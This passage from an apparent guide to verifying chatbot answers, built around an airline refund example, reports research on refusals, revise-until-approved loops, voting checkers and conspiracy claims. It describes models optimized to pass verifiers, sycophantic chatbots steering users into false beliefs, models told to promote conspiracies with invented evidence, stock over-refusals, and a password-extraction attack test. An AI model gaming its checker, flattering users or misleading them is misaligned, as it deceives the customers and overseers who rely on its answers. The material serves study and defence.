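Blocking prevents the error, but people dislike refusals even more than false answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 people in the United States AI replies to 18 general questions. The replies were a mix of true answers, false answers and, depending on the participant's group, zero, two or four refusals. Participants rated the false answers 0.82 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale, so they had some idea which was which, but they were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

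| Refusals among the 18 replies | Satisfaction with a bare refusal | Satisfaction with an explained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The explanation was a single clause, for example that the system had found conflicting information. It clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the smaller gain when they were frequent could be due to chance. The hypothetical verifier from the first worked example stops about 9% of drafts, close to the lower refusal rate in the study, so the airline should explain its refusals. Amazon's strict solver would stop 86%, far outside the range that Nahar and colleagues tested.

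In this experiment, refusing some questions did not make a system's other answers more credible. Participants rated answers from a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than answers from one that never did.

These ratings don't show that a false answer is better for the customer, because the participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and lost nothing by believing a wrong answer. Jake Moffatt had little reason to complain about Air Canada's chatbot until the airline refused to pay. Satisfaction scores can help a company estimate how much blocking displeases customers, but a company that tuned its chatbot by those scores alone would favour false answers over refusals.

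Partial answers annoy users less than bare refusals do. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people who played assigned roles and made sensitive requests to a chatbot. Bare refusals got the worst ratings. Explaining the refusal or suggesting another topic helped somewhat, and a partial answer cut the negative effect by more than half.

The partial answers in that study were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing. A customer told "Refund rules depend on the ticket", for example, might not notice that the question is still open. A verifier that has checked each claim separately can do better by delivering the supported claims and saying what is missing, as in the rewritten refund reply. Neither study tested this kind of reply, though it combines two features that people preferred to a bare refusal.

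### Rewriting with the verifier's feedback

Deleting unsupported claims is the simplest way to rewrite a draft. A system can also send the draft back to a language model with the verifier's findings, check the new version, and repeat. An and colleagues did this with customer policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the rules. Amazon's service approved 9% of the answers at first and 46% after three rounds of revision.

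Most of the gain came from answers with the finding Satisfiable, because that finding comes with one scenario that makes the answer true and one that makes it false, and the difference between them shows the generator which condition is missing. If the draft is "You can have a full refund" and the fare type is unknown, the first scenario might involve a Standard ticket and the second a Saver ticket.

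| First finding | Approved within five rounds | Average rounds, if approved |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% | 2.40 |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% | 1.45 |
| NoTranslations | 40.0% | 2.33 |
| TranslationAmbiguous | 24.6% | 1.71 |
| Impossible | 0% | – |

The last three findings usually point to a problem in the rules or variables, which revising the answer often can't fix.

The same verifier gave the feedback and approved or rejected the answers, so the 46% doesn't measure how many answers were correct. A second test shows how much approval and correctness can differ. An and colleagues ran the loop for up to ten rounds on the ConditionalQA-logic questions, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 revising the answers and different verifiers judging them. People had labelled 14 of the questions impossible to answer from the document.

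| Verifier in the loop | Approved at the start | After one round | After ten rounds | Unanswerable questions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 of 14 |
| Three model verdicts | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 of 14 |
| FACTS Grounding, by parts of the answer | 38.7% | 93.1% | 100% | 14 of 14 |
| One model verdict | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 of 14 |

The lenient verifiers approved nearly everything after a single round. An approval rate of 100% includes all the questions that had no answer, so it isn't evidence of success.

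Revising a draft until the verifier approves it selects for errors that the verifier can't detect. An approved draft is either supported or contains only errors that the verifier missed. Similarly, someone who keeps changing a word until the spelling checker accepts it can end up with a correctly spelled but wrong word. If a question has no supported answer, an invented one can pass only if the verifier misses the error. Each round gives the model another chance to produce such an answer, and the feedback indicates which wording to avoid.

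The count of 14 wrong approvals may be somewhat too high. A revised answer stating that the document doesn't address the question would be good, but it would apparently still count as a wrong approval.

An and colleagues also had other verifiers judge the final answers. When three model verdicts served as the judge, Amazon's service had a soundness of 89.9% and FACTS Grounding 54.2%. But the service's soundness was high partly because it had approved fewer than a quarter of the answers. The judge rejected about 43% of the answers the service approved and 46% of those FACTS Grounding approved. The judge also rejects many correct answers, so both verifiers may have been wrong less often than these figures suggest. The unanswerable questions are better evidence for the strict verifier, although there are only 14 of them.

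An operator can limit the damage by allowing only two or three rounds and having a different verifier check the final version. The operator should never send the second verifier's findings back to the generator, or the loop will optimize for passing that verifier too.

### Rewrites that turn hearsay into fact

A rewrite can preserve a claim and still change how certain it sounds. If an approved record reads "Card companies tell us that refunds usually arrive within two weeks", a model that shortens it might write "Refunds arrive within two weeks". The customer wouldn't learn that the estimate came from card companies or that some refunds take longer.

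*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) studies this problem in the notes that AI assistants store about their conversations. In one example, the remark "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" becomes a note that Alice gained administrator status on a particular date, and another program later gives her access because of that note. Kwon's free program, also called FACTWASH, compares each rewrite with its source and looks for lost negations, conditions, hedges such as "might", attributions such as "someone said", and dates. It also runs two checks on calculations. It reports any sentence it can't match to the source as uncheckable instead of passing it.

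The program mostly uses word lists. On text that Kwon hadn't used to build them, the lists found 94% of negations, but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. English has far fewer common ways to say "not" than to express doubt. Asking a language model whether a single sentence contained a hedge or an attribution raised the share found by 17 percentage points for hedges and 15 for attributions.

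Asking a language model to judge the whole rewrite was less reliable in a test on 44 stored notes, 20 of them misleading. A small model missed 14 of the 20, often because the main fact had survived. FACTWASH caught 95% of the misleading notes, though about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. On examples with deliberately unusual wording, the model caught 92% and FACTWASH 58%, so an operator might want to use both.

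Kwon also ran the program on mem0, software that stores such notes, using ten remarks based on hearsay. mem0 stored eight notes, and FACTWASH flagged five. These samples are small, and much of the evidence depends on Kwon's own labels. When Kwon labelled 40 notes a second time, only 70% of the labels stayed the same. The problem accounted for 11 of 20 bad notes from conversations full of hearsay, but only 2 of 29 from business email, where most bad notes contained invented or inferred claims.

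When a language model repairs a flagged note, FACTWASH runs the same checks on the repair. The airline should do this with every rewrite, even one that only joins the remaining claims into readable text. It also needs to run the full claim check again, because a rewrite can add or change claims.

### Trying again from scratch

Regeneration discards the draft and has the generator write a new one. This helps if the generator usually gets the answer right and the error was random, but it is risky if the generator can't produce a good answer.

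Suppose every draft for a question is bad and the verifier wrongly approves 2% of bad drafts. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in ten tries is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

In 50 tries it is 64%. A system that keeps trying until something passes will eventually deliver a bad answer to every such question.

Suppose the airline gets 10,000 questions. The model writes only good drafts for 9,500 of them and only bad drafts for the other 500. The verifier wrongly rejects 5% of good drafts and wrongly approves 2% of bad ones.

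| Drafts allowed | Good answers delivered | Bad answers delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,025 | 10 |
| 2 | 9,476 | 20 |
| 10 | 9,500 | 91 |

The second try adds 451 good answers and 10 bad ones. It is worthwhile under the original scoring, because the good answers gain about 900 units and the bad ones lose about 490. The next eight tries add only 24 good answers and about 72 bad ones, for a gain of about 48 units and a loss of nearly 3,600. By the third try, the generator can't answer most of the remaining questions.

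In practice, tries aren't fully independent. If the generator repeats the same mistake, the verifier will probably keep catching it, and further tries waste time but do little harm. Retrying is riskiest when the bad drafts vary a lot, because one of them may contain an error the verifier misses.

A retry works better when it brings in new information. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave a language model, Qwen3-32B, puzzles with one missing fact that the model could look up. In 33 of 512 responses, the model stated a conclusion without looking. Bronder then continued each of those 33 conversations in different ways. The model withdrew its conclusion in all 33 cases when it received evidence against it, but in none when it got another turn without new information. It also kept its conclusion every time it received evidence in favour.

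These were artificial puzzles, and a second model in the study always looked up the missing fact, so the results may not carry over to a customer chatbot. Still, they suggest that if the verdict is "not covered", the system should first search the certified set again, perhaps with different words, and ask for a new draft only if it finds something.

### Voting on each draft

Several checks on each draft make it harder for a bad one to get through. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, have n language models vote on each draft. If fewer than k approve, the generator writes a new one. If a single checker approves a draft with probability q and the checkers vote independently, the draft passes with probability

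A(q) = Σ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, f the chance that a checker approves a bad draft, and g the chance that it approves a good one. The share of bad answers among those delivered is then

b·A(f) / [b·A(f) + (1 − b)·A(g)].

Each delivered answer takes, on average, as much compute as (1 + nr) / [b·A(f) + (1 − b)·A(g)] drafts, where r is the ratio of the compute for one check to the compute for one draft.

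Watts and Sokol tested this on a maths problem. After GPT-4o-mini had answered, they used a scripted reply to insist on a wrong answer, and the model then gave a wrong answer 62% of the time. A single checker approved 20.6% of bad drafts and 72.9% of good ones. With six checkers, the share of delivered answers that were wrong fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single draft. In a second test, a customer service bot had to protect a password from an attacker, and its failure rate fell from 22% to 3.2%.

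The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its formula fits the results only with three.

| Threshold | Predicted wrong answers, maths | Predicted failures, password |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| 4 of 6 | 3.7% | 0.4% |

The predictions in the paper are also for a threshold of three, so the experiments probably used that threshold. If so, requiring one more vote might have removed most of the remaining errors.

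The formula is too optimistic, however, because it treats all bad drafts alike, when the more convincing ones are more likely to pass. Watts and Sokol therefore made a second estimate that gives each sampled draft its own approval rate. By this estimate, reducing the error rate tenfold on the maths problem takes about as much extra computing as ten drafts, instead of four. They calculate that enough checkers could bring errors down to one in a trillion, but they are extrapolating from 100 sampled drafts. The result also requires that some good draft be more convincing to the checkers than any bad one. A question with no good answer fails that condition, so even a system with voting needs a limit on the number of tries.

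### Checking before the draft is finished

Regeneration wastes the good part of a draft when the error comes near the end. Checking the text as the generator writes it can, in principle, save a great deal of work. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. A generator writes D digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only a string of zeros is acceptable. If the verifier checks only complete strings, the generator needs an average of 2ᴰ attempts of D steps each. If a perfect verifier checks every digit, the generator needs about two tries per digit, or 2D steps in total. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million steps compared with 40.

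This verifier has a harder job because it must decide whether an unfinished text can still be completed correctly. "Saver tickets are refundable" looks like an error, but the sentence might continue "if we cancel the flight". Stopping the generator too early loses a correct answer, while waiting for the full stop means finding an error late. Even then, the generator can back up. Botta and colleagues let their generator erase the last few tokens and continue from there, which improved accuracy and saved computation when it wrote test cases for computer programs. Their trained verifiers were imperfect, unlike the one in the example.

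Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use a classifier that predicts, after each token, how likely the finished answer is to be safe. The generator may choose only tokens that keep this probability at or above a cut-off c. If s is the chance that the generator would give a safe answer to a prompt without any help, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

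[c / (1 − c)] × the average of (1 − s)/s,

where the average covers prompts that led to safe answers. If s is 95% for every prompt, a cut-off of 0.5 disturbs at most 5.3% of safe answers, and a cut-off of 0.8 at most 21%. The limit assumes that the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. Since they never are, the researchers also describe how to choose the cut-off from a set of safe answers, using conformal methods. They tested the filter on harmful content, so the airline would have to train a classifier to predict whether a finished answer will be supported.

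Many chatbots display words as the generator writes them, so the customer may have read the two-week promise before a later check fails. The airline could instead check during generation, holding back each sentence until the verifier has checked it. It would still need a final check of the whole answer, because sentences that are each fine on their own can be misleading in combination.

### Handing over to a person

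When neither a rewrite nor a retry produces a supported answer, the system can pass the question to staff. This adds another option, with its own cost, to the cost rule. Suppose asking a person costs 5 units per question and the person always gets the answer right. If blocking a good answer costs only 2 units, asking a person is never worthwhile.

For a bereaved customer with hundreds of dollars at stake, blocking a good answer might cost 20. The airline should then deliver drafts with a risk below 2.4%, flag those between 2.4% and about 15%, hand over those between 15% and 75%, and block the rest. Blocking is the best choice above 75% only because the rule assigns no cost to blocking a bad draft. If leaving the customer without an answer costs 20 whether the draft is good or bad, the airline should hand over everything above 15%.

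Reviewing every stopped draft by hand takes a lot of staff. At five minutes per question, the hypothetical verifier from the first worked example would create about 77 hours of work per 10,000 drafts, and Amazon's strict solver would create about 714 hours.

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes research reports and combines blocking, editing and human review. A language model rates the severity of each problem from 1 to 3. The system blocks a report at level 3 and edits out the problem at levels 1 and 2. If the model's confidence in its rating is too low, a person reviews the case and can accept the rating, change it or rewrite the text. The required confidence is normally 0.5 but rises to 0.7 or 0.8 after signs of trouble, such as several severe problems in a row.

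This arrangement has two weaknesses for an airline. The system sends its questions to the user, but a customer can't confirm the airline's refund policy, so those questions have to go to staff. And when the model is confidently wrong, no question is sent, so the airline should also send staff a random sample of answers that the verifier approved with high confidence.

Staff can work faster if they see the draft, the doubtful claim and the closest approved passage together. If they keep getting the same question about payment times, the head of refunds can approve a new claim record, and the chatbot can answer that question from then on.

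## Conspiracy claims as a test case

An airline's head of refunds can settle a question about refunds by approving a new record, but approval can't establish what the airline did in secret. The airline also has a stake in how that question is answered.

Suppose a failed software update stops an airline's check-in system, and the airline cancels 86 flights, 31 of which it had overbooked. The airline compensates passengers who lose a seat to overbooking, but gives only a refund to those whose flights it cancels because of a computer failure. A theory spreads that managers staged the failure to save money. The theory is false, because an engineer's mistake caused the failure, but investigators have so far published only an interim report that leaves the cause open.

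A conspiracy theory explains an event as the result of secret actions by powerful people. Some of these theories are true, so a verifier can't reject a claim just because it alleges a conspiracy. Wording is a bigger problem, because an answer can mention a theory without asserting it and can also promote a theory that it never mentions.

### One theory in five forms

The certified set here consists of the interim report, the flight records and the compensation rules. A keyword rule stops any draft that contains "staged" or "cover-up". A source list stops any statement that doesn't cite an approved document. An entailment check stops any claim that doesn't follow from the certified set.

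| Form | Draft | Keyword rule | Source list | Entailment check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | "Managers staged the failure to avoid paying compensation." (cites a travel forum) | stops | stops | stops |
| Quoted | "Someone on a travel forum claims that managers staged the failure." (cites the forum) | stops | stops | stops, unless a record covers the post |
| Refuted | "Nobody staged the failure." (cites the interim report) | stops | passes | stops |
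| Hinted | "Why did the system fail on a morning with so many overbooked flights? Who saved money?" | passes | passes | passes |
| True facts, false inference | "The airline had overbooked 31 of the cancelled flights. It owes compensation for overbooking but not for a computer failure. Draw your own conclusion." (cites the records and rules) | passes | passes | passes |

The keyword rule blocks the refutation and lets both insinuations through. Adding "overbooked" to the list would catch them, but it would also block ordinary answers about overbooking.

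The source list catches the forum citation, whereas the points system in the Ancestor simulation let most fabricated sources through. But the list only checks that a claim cites a listed source, so the bare assertion would also pass if the generator cited the interim report instead of the forum.

The entailment check has trouble with the quotation. If the splitter drops "someone on a travel forum claims that", the verifier checks the theory instead of the report about it. Staff could add a record confirming that the post exists, but a weak entailment model might then treat that record as support for the theory, even though someone claiming a theory doesn't entail that it's true.

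The check also stops the refutation, "Nobody staged the failure," even though it is true. This is correct because the interim report leaves the cause open, so the refutation goes beyond what the report supports. The generator could instead write "The interim report contains no evidence that anyone staged the failure." To confirm that sentence, the verifier has to read the whole report, because a search that returns the three closest passages can't show that the rest of the report contains no such evidence.

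All three checks pass the last two drafts. The splitter may return no claims from the question, because a question asserts nothing, and every claim in the final draft is supported. If the final draft ended with "so the failure was no accident", the entailment check would have an unsupported claim to reject.

One possible remedy is to have a language model write down what a reader would conclude from the draft, and then check that conclusion as an extra claim. In this case, the model would write "managers staged the failure", and the verifier would return "not covered". But models are not good at this yet, judging by how poorly even the best whole-text method did on the reordered summaries of books and television episodes. An oversensitive model might also find a hint in a harmless question such as "Was yours one of the overbooked flights?"

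### Confirming a true detail

The customer's message can supply the false inference. Suppose a customer writes, "You overbooked 31 of those flights, so your managers staged the failure, didn't they?" The generator drafts, "Yes, the airline had overbooked 31 of the cancelled flights." The only claim in the draft is supported, but the "Yes" also appears to confirm that the managers staged the failure.

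The 2026 preprint *Combined values alignment and epistemic verification prevent delusional reinforcement in conversational AI* describes how a system that checks facts can fail. When a chatbot accurately confirms the true part of a delusional claim, the confirmation lends authority to the false conclusion. The researchers compared four versions of one language model: the bare model, the model with an explicit values constraint, the model with a fact-checking layer called Aletheia, and the complete system.

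The main test used 36 messages designed to show whether a chatbot reinforces a false or delusional belief. Human raters judged the answers without knowing which version had produced them. The bare model passed 3 of the 36 (8%), and each protected version passed at least 97%. A second test used 16 items that each combined a problem of values with a problem of fact. The complete system passed all 16, including seven on which neither the values constraint nor Aletheia was enough by itself. Its ratings also held steady over three increasingly emotional messages, whereas ratings fell by 1 point per message with the values constraint alone and by 0.75 with Aletheia alone.

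These results support the idea that checking facts and checking what an answer endorses are different jobs. They are much weaker evidence of how well the complete system works. Passing 16 of 16 is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five, and the researchers designed those items to need both protections. An AI did the rating, and a different one might have counted differently, as Masoero's four judges did. The researchers also have an interest in the system's success, because the architecture is their own and they recommend it as a benchmark for others. The preprint is about delusions, so its results may not apply to a customer who suspects an airline of cheating, which isn't a delusion.

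The airline's verifier should receive the customer's message as well as the draft. A better reply would confirm the overbooking but add that this doesn't show anyone staged the failure.

### How far accurate claims can mislead

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured how much a language model can shift belief with and without false claims in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

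| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing against | Change in belief, arguing for | False share of claims, arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |

Instructing the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds and left the arguments against the theories about as effective as before. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up not arguing for the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. It could still choose suggestive facts, leave out context, and combine true statements to imply something false.

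That 64% is a rough estimate of what a claim-by-claim verifier would miss, though it is probably too high because some false claims remained. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims on average, the model told to be accurate still raised belief by about five points.

The fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 23.2 points, and 40.7% of its claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by only 16.1 points, although 88.6% of its claims were false. The share of false claims is therefore a poor guide to how much an answer misleads people. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points, so an operator's choice of generator can matter as much as its choice of verifier.

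Accurate facts can have this effect even when nobody has instructed the chatbot to mislead. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated a chatbot that states only true facts but sometimes picks the one that most supports what the user already believes. According to PPC Land, the researchers counted how often a user ended a hundred-turn conversation 99% sure of something false. This happened less often than with chatbots that also invented facts, but it became more common as flattery increased, and the rise was measurable even when the chatbot flattered only one time in ten.

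A verifier that checks each reply separately would pass every message in such a conversation. To catch the problem, it would have to check which true facts the chatbot left out over many turns.

### How chatbots answer questions about conspiracies

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) posed as a casually curious user and asked seven chatbots 5 to 15 questions about each of nine conspiracy theories. Some questions were neutral, such as "Who killed JFK?", and others assumed the theory, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" The researchers coded the answers by hand. They collected the answers in late 2024, so the results describe older models.

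The wording of a question made little difference. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones. The choice of chatbot mattered more. Perplexity was the most consistent at countering theories with facts and pointing to reliable sources. A version of Grok with a "Fun Mode" joked about the theories and directed users to websites that dispute the official account of 9/11.

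Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, about two in five of those it received. One refusal suggested trying Google Search. Such a refusal keeps the chatbot from making a mistake, but it sends the user to look for the answer on pages that nobody has checked.

The assassination of John F. Kennedy produced the most non-committal answers. FitzGerald and colleagues treat such answers as potentially harmful, but also attribute the pattern to the number of open questions about the case. The same difficulty arises for a verifier, because an answer can accurately leave an open question open and still mislead by giving a rumour the same weight as an official inquiry.

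FitzGerald and colleagues argue against a list of forbidden theories because it can't keep up with new ones. They would rather have chatbots recognise conspiratorial ways of asking, whatever the subject. This would cover new theories, but the chatbot would have to guess a person's motives. A passenger might ask who saved money from the July failure simply out of curiosity. Checking the chatbot's answer against approved sources avoids that guess.

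More recent audits still find this problem. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims about the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. The sample of claims is small, and NewsGuard seeks business from companies that might want such audits.

Longer conversations may give different results from single questions. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), two research assistants and GPT-5 graded 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o, but it remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) found that earlier messages made some models worse, while safer models used the established relationship to help redirect the user. An audit based on single questions, like FitzGerald and colleagues', could therefore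 overrate one chatbot and underrate another.

### Refusing or answering with evidence

Refusing to discuss a conspiracy theory avoids spreading it but doesn't correct it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested two alternatives to refusal in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another within days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The main results cover 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all of whom held conspiratorial views about the event.

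The researchers assigned participants at random to one of three groups. One group talked for about seven minutes on average with a language model instructed to persuade them out of the theory. Another read a list of 15 facts with sources. The third debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the conversation about the theory lowered belief by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second, compared with the debate about pets. The list of facts lowered it by only about one point.

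In these experiments, the group that talked about pets is the closest comparison to people whose chatbot declines to discuss the theory. Nobody received an actual refusal, and a refusal might make a suspicious person more suspicious. Still, the results support answering, and they suggest that a link to a page of facts is a weak substitute for a conversation.

But the conversation also introduced errors that weren't in the list of facts. In 34 cases the model wrongly denied that Kirk had been murdered, probably because the killing happened after its training data ended. The researchers had checked the list in advance, so a verifier that used it as its certified set should have stopped the denial as contradicted.

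No one has tested whether a conversation checked by such a verifier would still lower belief by seven points. The other set of experiments gives some reason to think it would, since telling the model to be accurate hardly weakened its arguments against the theories.

The model also lowered belief when it had few facts to offer, by about as much as in the Kirk experiment. Almost nothing was public about the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied less on evidence than it does with older theories and more on stressing how much remained unknown. The researchers didn't vary the model's approach at random, so they can't tell which part of it worked, but the result suggests that a chatbot can persuade people without overstating its case.

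The effect on later events was weaker. People who had discussed the Trump shooting were less likely to see a cover-up in a second attempt on his life two months later, but those who had discussed Kirk's death were no less likely than others to hold conspiratorial views about a later church shooting.

A serious objection to using these results as a guide is that the researchers had told the model which side to take. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that models can move belief just as far in the opposite direction. A chatbot told to argue against every conspiracy theory might also talk people out of believing a true one. Costello, Rabb and colleagues hope it would fail when evidence of a real conspiracy is available, but they didn't test this.

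### A theory that turned out to be true

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from diesel cars on the road. Two Volkswagens gave off many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, although the same models had passed their official tests. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In September 2015 it admitted that it had programmed its cars to detect a test and reduce their emissions only then. In 2017 it pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included conspiracy.

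If a customer had asked a car dealer's chatbot in January 2015 whether Volkswagen was cheating, a verifier whose certified set contained only the company's statements might have marked "Volkswagen cheats in emissions tests" as contradicted. If the set had also included the road measurements, and the company's explanation had not been treated as established, the verdict would have been "not covered". In both cases the verifier would have withheld a true claim for the next eight months.

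People who object to such vetoes point out that the first evidence of a secret often comes from someone not on any approved list, while the institutions on the list may be the ones keeping the secret. The damage is greater if thousands of chatbots use the same list, because they all withhold the claim at the same time.

The first reason for the veto is that conspiracy theories are rarely true. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an AI system check the theories their participants named, it rated 91% false and only 2% true. A chatbot that asserted them all would be wrong far too often for the cost rule to allow delivery. These percentages may understate how many of the theories are true, because a check against today's web tends to count a true but unconfirmed theory as false.

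A verifier also doesn't stop anyone from investigating. Engineers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions, and a chatbot that repeated the accusation earlier would have added no evidence. In January 2015, a chatbot could usefully and accurately have told a customer that researchers had measured far higher emissions on the road, that Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and that nobody had yet established the reason.

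The veto would have done the most harm if it had also blocked the measurements. An operator can reduce that risk by approving independent research before regulators reach a verdict, but this also lets in more errors, because some early findings turn out to be wrong. Whoever certifies contested claims has to decide how much early research to admit. At the very least, a company's denial of misconduct should go into the set of certified claims as "the company denies it" and not as a fact.

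### "Not supported by these sources" or "false"

The reply a customer sees should match the verifier's verdict. "Not supported by these sources" is accurate whether the verdict is "not covered" or "contradicted", but only a "contradicted" verdict justifies calling a claim "false".

When new evidence arrives, adding a true statement to the certified set can change a verdict from "not covered" to "supported" without any approved claim having been wrong. A correct verdict of "contradicted" can't change in this way, because the set still entails everything it did before the addition. If a claim that the verifier called false turns out to be true, either the set contained an error or the verifier misjudged what followed from it. After Volkswagen's admission, the dealer who had approved the company's denial as a fact would have had to withdraw it, while the dealer who had approved the measurements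 would only have had to add the admission.

The verifier should call a claim "false" when reliable, independent sources rule it out. For example, a set of certified claims that includes a good history of spaceflight contradicts the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. The milder label "not supported" would be less accurate here, because it suggests that the matter is open and could lead an answer to give a rumour the same weight as the evidence.

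"Not supported by these sources" can also serve a company that has something to hide. If the airline left the interim report out of its certified set, its chatbot could truthfully give that reply about almost anything to do with the July failure. And customers may hear the phrase as a polite "no", or as a sign that the airline can't deny the accusation. Naming the sources and what they leave open makes both readings less likely:

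"Investigators published an interim report on 2 August. They found that a software update had failed, but they don't yet know why. Their report contains no evidence that anyone staged the failure."

The airline should set the records behind this reply to expire on the day the final report is published. If the investigators then establish that an engineer made a mistake, the chatbot can tell customers the theory is false.

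## Testing the verifier before and after release

The airline has to compare its verifier's verdicts with those of careful human readers to find out how often the verifier is wrong. It does this before release to decide whether the verifier is good enough, and again afterwards because the questions, the generator and the certified set all change.

### Building a test set

A sound test takes five steps:

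1. Draw questions at random from real customer messages, and have the generator answer them as it would in service.
2. Add drafts with constructed errors, in case the generator makes too few of its own.
3. Have people compare every draft with the certified set without seeing the verifier's verdict.
4. Split the drafts in two. Staff can use one part to adjust cut-offs and instructions, but nobody looks at the other part, the held-out set, until the system is final.
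5. Run the whole system on the held-out set, and report the wrong approval rate and the wrong rejection rate for each subject and each action.

Labellers shouldn't see the verifier's verdict, because someone who has just read "supported" may look less carefully for an error. Using a language model as the labeller can hide the verifier's mistakes. If a test set has 100 errors, and the verifier stops 40 and passes 60, a labelling model with similar weaknesses might label the 40 as errors but only 10 of the 60. The measured wrong approval rate would be 10 out of 50, or 20%, when the true rate is 60%.

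Staff need separate figures for each subject because an average can hide bad results on refunds. They also need separate figures for each action because rewriting and retrying let through more errors that the verifier can't detect. Testing the verifier on saved drafts doesn't reveal these extra errors. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a verifier caught fewer errors in the running system than in saved text, partly because it could catch an error only if the generator produced the wrong claim again in a form the verifier could check.

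### Natural and constructed errors

Natural errors are the ones the generator makes by itself. According to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), they are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model, and costly to label. If 5% of the airline's drafts are unsupported, staff have to read about 6,000 drafts to collect 300 unsupported ones. At five minutes each, that takes 500 hours.

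Constructed errors take much less work to label, because whoever changes "30 days" to "60 days" knows the new figure is wrong. Staff should also delete conditions, such as the Saver exception. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were harder to detect than contradictions or inventions, for both people and models.

A middle way, which *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) calls semi-natural, is to create conditions in which the generator is likely to make mistakes and then collect them. For example, the airline could hide the refund page from its generator and ask about refunds. The resulting errors are the generator's own, but the set will contain too many invented claims and too few misreadings.

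A verifier can catch most planted errors and still miss many of the errors a model makes on its own. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from a database and withholds answers it scores as doubtful. The researchers planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each. The system withheld every error of the four kinds that fixed code could check, and 70–90% of the errors that needed a language model's judgement. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers its own model produced.

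*HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector only on constructed errors in reviews of research papers, then ran it on 1,161 real reviews, in which people had found 20 genuine errors. The detector caught all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews (about 250), so only about one flag in 14 was right.

Constructed errors also make it hard to count wrong rejections. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 documents and counted every other finding as a false alarm, even if it identified an error already in the document. People therefore have to read the whole draft, not just the altered sentence. *OptArgus* (2026) tests a detector separately on clean examples, planted errors and natural errors, with experts labelling the natural ones. The airline should report results from natural and constructed examples side by side and never average them.

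### What a small test can prove

If a verifier makes no wrong approvals in a test, its true rate may still be well above zero. Let a be the true wrong approval rate and n the number of unsupported answers in the test. The chance that the verifier stops all of them is (1 − a)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of a at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − a)ⁿ = 0.05, so a = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

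With n = 18, the limit is 15.3%. The vetted Ryanair rules let through none of 18 incorrect answers, but they could still let through one in seven in the long run. To bring the limit down to 1%, the airline needs to test the verifier on 299 unsupported answers with no wrong approvals. The airline needs 473 answers if the verifier wrongly approves one, and 628 if it wrongly approves two.

These numbers apply separately to each rate the airline wants to establish. To show that the wrong approval rate is below 1% for baggage, for refunds and for bereavement fares, the airline needs about 300 unsupported answers on each subject. The answers also have to be a random sample of the errors the verifier will receive, because 300 copies of the same altered deadline provide little more evidence than one.

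### Carolina Guide and its 14 forbidden questions

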